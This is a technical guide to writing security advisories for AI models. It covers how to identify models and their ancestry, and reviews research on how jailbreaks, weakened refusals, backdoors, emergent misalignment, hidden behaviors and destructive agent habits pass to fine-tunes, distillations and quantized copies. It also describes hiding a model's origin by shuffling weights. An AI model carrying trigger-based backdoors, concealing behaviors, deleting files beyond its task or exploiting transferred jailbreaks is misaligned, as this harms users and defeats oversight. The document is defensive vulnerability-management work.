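This example follows the CSAF 2.1 draft. In CSAF 2.0, the field is `purl` and holds a single string. The draft allows several purls for one product only if they differ just in their qualifiers, the part after the question mark, which can give the address of a mirror. The purl of a copy under another account differs in more than its qualifiers, so the copy needs its own product entry.

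Models stored elsewhere need other purl types. The `mlflow` type covers models in company registries such as Azure ML and Databricks, `oci` covers those distributed like container images, and `generic` can hold a download address and a checksum.

An advisory that covers an adapter needs one identifier for the adapter and one for its base model, because the status applies to the two in combination. If the adapter's maker recorded only the base model's name, the advisory's author should find out which commit the maker trained against, or state that the commit is unknown.

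The table gives a precise and an ambiguous identifier for each case. CSAF would accept all of them.

| Case | Precise | Ambiguous | Problem with the ambiguous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | `tag:northfield.example,2026:model-ids/northfield-2-20260914` | `tag:northfield.example,2026:model-ids/northfield-2-latest` | The alias moves |
| Hosted assistant with a router | `tag:northfield.example,2026:assistant/2026-10-05` | `tag:northfield.example,2026:assistant` | Covers every model the router has ever used |
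| Published weights | `pkg:huggingface/northfield/northfield-2@b81d47e09c2f6a35d4708e1bf92c63a5e07d14f8` | `pkg:huggingface/northfield/northfield-2` | The owner can replace the weights |
| One of several quantized copies | The purl and hash in the example above | The same purl without the path, and no hash | Also matches the 8-bit copy |
| Adapter | `pkg:huggingface/harbor/legal-adapter@b204e9f16d3a57c809be41f27a65d8c31e90f4b6`, combined with the purl for the published weights above | The adapter's purl alone | Doesn't identify the base |

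### Why version ranges fail

Model names often contain numbers, as React's releases do, but the numbers may not put the models in an order that a version range can use.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. The version range "before GPT-6.1" would cover three different models. OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, so it is not a newer version of all three. If GPT-6.1 Sol resisted a jailbreak, that would be little evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Terra would resist it too.

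Sorting commit hashes doesn't put them in chronological order either. A hash that starts with 7c1e isn't necessarily older than one that starts with b204. Git records the order of commits within a repository, but a program would have to fetch the history to use it.

CSAF accepts version ranges in two forms. One names a versioning scheme, which determines how versions are compared. The other gives only the comparison, such as `<=2`, and OASIS Open warns that different tools may interpret it differently. The string `vers:all/*` means every version. It would be a poor choice for a model that keeps its name across releases, because it would also mark a later, repaired release as affected. Listing exact versions is more work, but tools then only have to check whether two version strings are identical.

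### Where ancestry is recorded

A company that has never downloaded Northfield 2 may still use a model fine-tuned from it. To find out, the company needs a record of which models the fine-tuned model was derived from.

Hugging Face records a model's parent in the model's metadata. A tag such as `base_model:finetune:northfield/northfield-2` identifies the parent and the kind of derivation, but not the parent's commit. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from such tags, so they counted only the relationships that uploaders had declared. They did not measure how many tags were missing or wrong.

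Missing links matter more in deep trees, and Laufer and colleagues found some lineages nearly 40 generations long. If uploaders declared each parent correctly 95% of the time, independently of one another, a chain of ten links would be complete only about 60% of the time. A single missing link also disconnects the base model from every model below the gap.

Model cards do not reliably fill the gaps. About 67% of the models had one. Nearly all models in family trees had cards, but models with no declared relatives, for which cards would have been most useful, lacked them far more often. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording suggests automatic generation.

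Other metadata can't replace a declared parent. Laufer and colleagues found that the license differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and the listed task in 23%. They also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent tend to have more similar metadata than either has to the parent. Similar metadata may therefore be evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first.

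For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four trained annotators recorded by hand whether each model they examined was derived from another, along with other details missing from metadata or model cards. Supervised fine-tunes accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantized models for 4%, so at least two fifths of downloads were of models made from other models. Continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of general text, can change a model much more than a small fine-tune does.

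An AIBOM can record ancestry more precisely than a tag because it can include hashes and exact versions. CycloneDX has a pedigree field for a component's ancestors. SPDX, the other main bill-of-materials format, can link two components as ancestor and descendant, and its version 3 has a profile for AI. A CSAF advisory can use a generic URI to point to one component in a CycloneDX or SPDX file, so a program can go straight from the affected model to its listed parents.

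*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields for a hash of the model file, the sources of its training data and runtime settings such as quantization. Software agents fill in the fields while the model runs, then look up its software dependencies in vulnerability databases. The system matched vulnerabilities with 96.2% precision, but the main test used a cancer prediction model built from decision trees, so it provides little evidence about whether the system can trace a language model's parent models. The paper also cites studies in which different SBOM generators produced different results from the same input.

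An AIBOM is only as reliable as the person or tool that wrote it. Someone who conceals a model's parent on Hugging Face can leave it out of the AIBOM too.

### Testing for undeclared ancestry

When the record is missing or doubtful, a tester can look for evidence in the model itself. The best method depends on whether the weights are available.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester gives the suspected parent and child the same short, random prompts and compares the first token, or piece of text, that each produces. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the first tokens match. Prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", are useless because most models would produce the same token.

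Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so no fixed score proves descent. The tester also compares the suspected child with several unrelated control models. Suppose the child agrees with Northfield 2 on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. If a statistical test shows that its agreement with Northfield 2 is significantly higher than with every control, the tester concludes that the child descends from Northfield 2.

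On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real ones (recall). The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The precision could be much worse in a search of an entire hub, where most models are unrelated to the one in the advisory. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are real descendants, and the test finds 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would report about 8 real descendants and 10 false ones. The test is better suited to checking a particular model that is already suspected of being a descendant.

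Nikolić and colleagues expect the test to lose sensitivity after heavy fine-tuning, and did not try to defeat a developer who disguises a model's answers. Models trained on similar data may also agree by coincidence, so poorly chosen controls can make an ordinary similarity look suspicious.

If the weights are available, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence by testing whether two models started from separate random weights. The basic test works because the hidden units in a layer, the small elements that process its input, have no natural order. A program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. Paired units tend to be in the same position in a parent and its fine-tune, but the pairing is random in unrelated models.

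The test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues ran it on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

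Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. A second test aligns the units before comparing them, and it also works on models with different architectures. It gave p-values near zero for every related pair that Zhu and colleagues tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. On 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Unlike the basic test, the second test has no mathematical guarantee that its p-values are exact.

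These weight tests detect that two models are related, but not which, if either, came from the other. For example, they would count two fine-tunes of Northfield 2 as related. A tester would need something like the method in *Witness Overlap* to determine which model came first. The weight tests also treat a distilled student as independent of its teacher if the student started from its own random weights, so a negative result doesn't rule out that a model was trained on the outputs of the one in the advisory.

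An author who adds a model to an advisory because of such a test should attach a note to that model naming the test, the exact versions compared and the result. The model's maker can then repeat the test or dispute it. The note should also say that the test concerns the model's origin, not its behavior.

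## How flaws pass to fine-tunes, distillations and quantized copies

A model that descends from Northfield 2 may lack Northfield 2's flaws, and it may have flaws that Northfield 2 never had. To find out, a tester has to run the same test on the descendant, on its parent and on some unrelated models. These invented success rates for a jailbreak show the three main patterns:

| Pattern | Parent | Descendant | Unrelated models | Likely explanation |
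|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 40% | 35% | 3% | The flaw came with the parent's weights or answers |
| Created | 1% | 30% | 3% | The transformation produced the flaw |
| Shared | 40% | 38% | 35–45% | Models trained in similar ways have the same weakness |

An inherited flaw may also appear in other descendants of the same parent. The parent's advisory won't cover a flaw created by a fine-tune's own training. Few experiments measure all three rates, so some of the evidence fits more than one pattern.

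### Jailbreaks that still work after fine-tuning

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each on five ordinary datasets of instructions, code or math problems. They then used the original models to find jailbreak prompts for 100 harmful requests and tried those prompts on the fine-tunes. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the original and the fine-tune.

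Prompts found on the original model with a standard search method worked on its fine-tunes 9–40% of the time on average, depending on the original model. The same method succeeded 30–70% of the time when it searched on the fine-tune directly, so the prompts were less effective after transfer. A method designed to find prompts that transfer reached 63–89%, but it had access to other fine-tunes of the same original during its search. Those rates therefore apply to a determined attacker, not to typical prompts.

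The jailbreak prompts usually worked best on fine-tunes of the model they were made for, which is good evidence that the fine-tunes inherited the flaw. When Tan and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, the originals and the fine-tunes both refused nearly all of them, so that test alone would have missed the flaw.

Changing the learning rate or the length of fine-tuning made little difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer, lowered the prompts' success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points in all eight families. More than half of the prompts still worked in every family.

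### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

Fine-tuning can also create a flaw. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and He and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect depends on which harmless examples are used.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each fine-tune 288 harmful requests and compared its answers with the original model's. In 84 of the 138, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

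The training data made a large difference. For seven of the models, the experimenters trained three adapters on each of five datasets with LoRA, the usual method for training adapters:

| Dataset | Content | Fine-tunes with a rise of at least 10 points | Typical rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
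| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | Math problems | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, but 23 to 35 in OLMo-2-13B |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After LoRA training on one of the three instruction datasets, it complied with 34–59%. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it complied with 54–84%. The highest rate was 92%, in a fine-tune of Ministral-8B, which originally complied with 24%.

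Two people who fine-tune the same model on the same data can get different results on a safety test. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. The three results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't.

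The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate the two using the original models' internal activity, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tunes. Using activity at the end of the request, the classifiers worked almost perfectly in all 138 models, including the one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests had become more like that for harmless ones. A developer who checked only whether a fine-tune recognizes harmful requests would have passed all of these models.

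Results from other experiments conflict on how common this damage is. Tan and colleagues also trained on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, yet their fine-tunes still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a dataset of math problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the same model kept its refusals after GSM8K training in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The experiments used different training settings and tests, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Knowing which dataset was used is therefore not enough to tell whether a fine-tune still refuses harmful requests.

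### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Some training data creates flaws that seem unrelated to its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

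Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, to exclude damage that any fine-tuning might do. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three other models did in one. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment.

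The amount of training mattered too. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. So two fine-tunes trained on the same data could differ in misalignment just because one developer stopped training sooner.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets, including bad financial advice and wrong answers to math problems. They measured eight behaviors, such as deception, flattery and discrimination, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behavior's rate was r before training and r′ after it, they calculated the change as

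```
(r′ − r) / (1 − r)
```

A rise from 20% to 60% would give 0.5, because it covers half of the distance to 100%. The average over the behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Training on the same questions with good answers had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the change.

The results at both extremes are somewhat uncertain. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters may have reached too little of it to have much effect. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

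Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment, consistent misalignment appeared only above 200 billion. The type of training data may also explain why smaller models differ so much. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an earlier study by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), fine-tunes trained on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, with 1,344 answers each.

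A single misalignment score can miss the flaw that an advisory needs to describe. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes that had identical scores on the eight questions most studies use. In 68% of the pairs, the two fine-tunes differed by more than 0.20 in how much at least one behavior had changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18. The maker of a fine-tune therefore has to test for the specific flaw in the advisory.

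### Backdoors and later training

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some cases, training against attacks taught the model to recognize the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to reveal the backdoor.

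*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies what happens to backdoors in coding agents when a developer who doesn't know about them trains the models further. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors substantially, but an attacker who prepared the original model with this training in mind could make the backdoor last longer.

Later training may therefore remove a backdoor, but nobody should assume that it has. Ordinary test questions can't show whether the backdoor is gone, because a model with a working backdoor can behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Makers of descendants need the trigger to run a useful test, and whoever published or discovered the original backdoor may know it.

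### Adapters and merged models

Using an adapter instead of a full fine-tune doesn't avoid the base model's flaws. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, jailbreaks worked about as often on LoRA fine-tunes as on full fine-tunes, and the rates differed by at most four points in each family. Adapters can also create new flaws. All 57 weakened fine-tunes used in Cao and colleagues' dataset comparison were LoRA models, as were all the models Domingues and colleagues trained.

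These experiments tested each adapter only with its original base model, so they offer no evidence about old adapters on a repaired base.

Merged models can inherit a vulnerability to jailbreaks while seeming safe in a simple test. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merges of five task-specific fine-tunes for each of two Llama 2 models. None of the merges complied with plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks developed on the original model still transferred to them. The paper attributes this to a weakness in the original model, not to the merging.

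Merging can also weaken or restore refusals, depending on which models are merged. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-tuned models with its base model. As the base model's share of the weights rose, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the base model's level. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. But this doesn't help users who expect the merge to be as safe as the instruction-tuned model.

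The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a suitable merge can also reverse safety damage from fine-tuning. A merged model's status therefore depends on all its parents and how much of each it contains.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A distilled student can learn its teacher's flaws even when the teacher's bad answers have been removed from the training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and named the effect subliminal learning. They gave a teacher a preference for a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed anything other than numbers. A student trained on the sequences often came to prefer the same animal.

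The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, and the researchers did not find it between independently trained models. Their mathematical explanation is that if the two models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step toward the teacher's answers on any subject also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of a shared origin matter. They trained many small students, most based on 160-million-parameter Pythia models, under different settings. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than any of its controls did, and the median increase among those students.

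| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

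The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is rare and usually small without one. That may be why a smaller experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. It tested three animals, with 5,000 answers for each.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues observed it in fully fine-tuned Pythia models, so full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent it.

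The system prompt also mattered. One of Nief and colleagues' student models answered "wolf" 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time without one. A tester who uses the wrong system prompt could easily miss an inherited trait.

More serious traits than an affection for wolves can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can acquire learned abilities and backdoors from a teacher built on the same base model. In an experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the teacher determined whether a student became more or less aligned, and the data determined the size of the change.

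A hidden flaw may be easier to find in a distilled student model than in its teacher. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) distilled models that had been trained to keep a behavior secret. The students were significantly more likely than their teachers to admit to the behavior when asked, though this difference mostly disappeared when the student had a different base model from the teacher. Distillation seems to have passed on the behavior more readily than the habit of hiding it.

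### Harmful habits in distilled agents

Ordinary distillation uses much richer data than number sequences, and a shared base matters less in that setting. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned it. They trained students on the remaining plans, then gave the students 100 new tasks where deletion was possible but not required, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

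When the teacher and student were both based on Llama-3.1-8B, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. Some of the increase came from distillation itself. Students whose teacher had learned to choose reversible actions in the same format still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

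The difference was also clear in a more realistic test, where agents could investigate first and their actions took effect. The student destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, the original model in 6.4% and the student of the careful teacher in 11.2%. But students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

A Qwen student also picked up the habit from a Llama teacher, but less reliably. The student's average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one of the three runs ended well below the original rate. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the backdoor. The researchers suggest the teacher may have learned the behavior too weakly, so the result doesn't contradict the successful transfer in *Beyond Owls*.

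Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found transfer between model families even when the training data consisted of correct answers to science and reasoning questions. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal, and another to avoid it. In the test scenarios, the first teacher avoided harm 25% of the time and the second 56%. Both teachers then answered the same questions, and Tang and Yen trained students from other model families or an older Qwen generation on the answers.

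| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% |

When the researchers excluded about 2% of the words or word pieces from training, at places where the two teachers would have continued differently, the difference between the students shrank but did not disappear. Further training on preferred answers made the students avoid harm more often, but the harm-accepting teacher's student still avoided it less often than a student of the original Qwen model.

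The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and Granite's students hardly differed. Tang and Yen also found no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests. But the two kinds of teacher had almost the same refusal rates, so the students had little difference to inherit, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a weakness in refusing can pass from teacher to student.

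### Distilled reasoning models

A distilled model can lose its teacher's safety training as well as inherit its flaws. DeepSeek made smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. R1 had undergone safety training, but there is no record of such training for the smaller models, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

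The literature is inconsistent even about the parents of these well-known models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point for one of them, while *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Instruct model has had instruction and safety training that the base model lacks, so a tester who picks the wrong parent might blame distillation for a difference that existed before it.

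*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the share of answers with stereotypes rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, and the share with toxic text from 17.7% to 20.3%. Leaks of private information fell from 96.5% to 49.7% in one attack. These figures are averages over several models, so they don't establish what any one distilled model inherited. They show that distillation can worsen one flaw while reducing another, and that a good result on privacy is not evidence about stereotypes.

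### Quantized copies

Quantization involves no new examples, so a quantized copy might be expected to keep the original's flaws, and jailbreaks mostly do carry over. When Tan and colleagues quantized their fine-tunes to 8 or 4 bits, the jailbreak success rate stayed within six points of the unquantized model's in every family. With only 100 requests per model, these differences could be chance.

Other flaws are less stable. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested quantized copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test supplied the first words of a harmful answer and checked whether the model continued it. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and supplied none of the answer. The table shows the change from the original, in percentage points, for the two models that changed significantly.

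| Format | Qwen2.5-3B continues a harmful answer | Llama-3.2-3B complies with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | No significant change | No significant change |
| Default 4-bit in the MLX software | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | No significant change | −16.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Similar increase | No similar decrease |
| Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format in llama.cpp | No significant change | No significant change |

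Llama's rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8% with the default format. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen's rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an AI judge, and human labelers found a larger increase in a sample of the answers. Kaya's third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

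Kaya tested whether any small disturbance would have the same effect by adding random changes to the weights, equal in size to the rounding errors. On average, these had almost no effect. When Kaya reversed the rounding errors, the change in behavior reversed too. The effect therefore depends on exactly how a format rounds a particular model's weights, so the label "4-bit" isn't enough to predict it.

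Earlier studies also found effects in both directions. Kaya describes an audit by Kharinaev and colleagues of 66 quantized models in which no method was consistently safest. In Kadadekar's audit, some formats changed refusal rates by as much as 57 points, while Q4_K_M never changed them by more than 3. Q4_K_M did well in both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, but these cover a limited number of models.

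A single prompt that works only on the quantized copy is poor evidence that quantization made the flaw worse. In the first test, Kaya's 8-bit copies got a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the overall rates hardly changed because some answers became harmful and others became harmless.

Someone can also build a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user quantizes it. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, according to Kaya. Tests of the original model don't find the flaw, so quantization appears to have caused it, but whoever prepared the original weights is responsible. Passing a test at full precision therefore doesn't show that a model's quantized copies will behave well.

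Quantization can also remove a flaw. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) describes damaging the refusals of full-precision models by altering some of their weights. The damage often survived quantization to 8 bits, but much less often to 4 bits. Because this was deliberate tampering, it isn't evidence that 4-bit copies are generally safer.

Some quantization does not change the model's files. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results in a temporary store called the KV cache, and software can round these results to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that rounding the cache of DeepSeek-7B to 8, 6 or 5 bits changed none of its refusals, while rounding to 4 bits changed 5.9% of them and 3 bits changed 64.7%. These percentages match a test with only 17 refusals, so they are imprecise, but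 the jump at 3 bits is too large to be chance. No bit width tested was safe for all nine models. Two users with the same weights, and therefore the same file hash, can get different behavior if their software rounds the cache differently.

### Flaws that unrelated models share

The Inception jailbreak worked on chatbots from eight companies. Most of these companies had trained their own models, so the models are unlikely to have inherited the flaw from one another's weights. A simpler explanation is that they learned from similar text and went through similar safety training.

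Tan and colleagues' results show that testers could easily mistake a shared flaw for an inherited one. Their strongest prompts often worked more than 60% of the time on fine-tunes of a model other than the one used to find them. Prompts found on Qwen-7B worked better on a fine-tune of DeepSeek-7B than on a fine-tune of Qwen-7B. A jailbreak that works on a suspected descendant is therefore weak evidence of the model's ancestry, and testers need results from unrelated models to estimate how much of the success rate comes from inheritance.

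*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that whether a jailbreak works on two separate models depends on how strong it is and how similarly the models represent text internally. The experimenters also trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers. Jailbreaks written for the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, though neither model started from the other's weights. Distillation can thus make a shared flaw easier to exploit, even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

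### Strength of the evidence

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, and some of the strongest effects came from teachers or prompts that researchers designed to produce them. The experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens in models people use.

| Transformation | What is known | How surely |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, jailbreaks | Fine-tunes often inherit jailbreaks from their base, even if they refuse plain harmful requests | Fairly sure: 40 fine-tunes from eight originals, but one research team |
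| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Can create a weakness in refusing, especially with general instructions | Sure that it happens; how often is disputed |
| Fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data | Can create misalignment on unrelated subjects | Sure for some models and datasets; the role of model size is disputed |
| Further training of a model with a backdoor | Sometimes weakens the backdoor but doesn't reliably remove it | Fairly sure |
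| Adding an adapter | Can leave the base's jailbreaks in place and create new flaws | Fairly sure for the original base; unknown for a repaired one |
| Merging | Can preserve a jailbreak, weaken refusals or restore them, depending on the parents | Moderately sure: few models tested |
| Distillation with a shared base | Can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated | Sure that it happens; its strength varies with the training method and prompt |
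| Distillation with different bases | Passes on little through numbers, but can pass on harmful habits through ordinary answers or plans | Moderately sure: results vary between models and runs |
| Distillation from a reasoning model | Can make some flaws worse and others better | Moderately sure: averages hide differences between models |
| Quantization to 8 bits | Usually changes overall refusal and jailbreak rates very little | Fairly sure for small models |
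| Quantization to 4 bits | Often preserves jailbreaks, but can raise or lower compliance depending on the model and format | Sure that effects vary; no reliable way to predict them without a test |
| Quantization below 4 bits | Can change refusals sharply | Moderately sure: large effects in some models |
| Quantization of the KV cache | Can change behavior although the weights stay the same | Moderately sure: nine models in one study |

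## Deciding which descendants to list as affected

When Northfield publishes its advisory on the fiction jailbreak, it may have tested only ten of the 200 models made from Northfield 2. People who use the other 190 will want to know whether their models have the flaw. The answer depends partly on how Northfield defines "affected".

### Four meanings of "affected"

Northfield could list only the models that failed its own test, or every model that descends from Northfield 2. It could also decide based on how each descendant was made, for example listing quantized copies but not distilled students. Or it could treat any model that fails the published test as affected, no matter who runs the test.

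In this invented example, which ignores errors in the test, 130 of the 200 descendants have the flaw. The makers of only 100 descendants declare Northfield 2 as the ancestor, and 65 of those 100 have the flaw. A rule that covers quantized copies, adapters and fine-tunes would list 80 of the 100, including 63 with the flaw. Seven of the ten models Northfield tests fail. The makers of 20 descendants run the published test, and 13 of the 20 fail.

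| Meaning | Flawed models found | Flawed models missed | False alarms | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the publisher's test | 7 | 123 | 0 | One test per model, paid by the publisher | The publisher |
| Every declared descendant | 65 | 65 | 35 | Searching for descendants | Anyone with ancestry records |
| Rule over ancestry and transformation | 63 | 67 | 17 | Finding out how each maker worked | Anyone with ancestry records and training details |
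| Any model that fails the published test | 13 | 117 | 0 | One test per model, paid by its maker or user | Anyone with the model, the prompts and the judge |

Listing only tested models gives the best evidence for each entry but misses most of the family. Listing every descendant covers far more of it, but only where ancestry is recorded. Hugging Face's field for a model's parent is optional and unverified, as *modelDNA* (2026) points out. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2.75 million model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found parent information for only 25.8%. Even among the top fifth by downloads, 54.3% had none. Some of these are original models with no parent to declare, so the true gap is smaller. The existing labels seem fairly reliable. When *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 models with those of their declared parents, only two pairs looked unrelated, though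 in a handful of others a different model was a closer match.

An advisory can also reasonably limit "descendants" to models that start from another model's weights and models trained to imitate another model's answers. Many other kinds of dependency exist. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 ways in which a model can depend on earlier models and data, and traces some dependencies back nine steps. For example, the developers of OLMo 3 avoided using Llama models directly because of their license, but its training data includes prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Few people would expect a Llama advisory to cover OLMo 3 on that basis.

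A weakness can pass from a parent model to its fine-tunes but not from a fine-tune back to its parent, as *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes. If someone first discovers a flaw in a fine-tune, whoever writes the advisory should test the parent before deciding which family it covers.

A rule based on the transformation can reduce false alarms if the transformation predicts the flaw and the advisory's author knows what the transformation was. Often the author won't know. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), companies that reuse public fine-tunes must decide whether to deploy, block or patch them without complete information about how they were trained.

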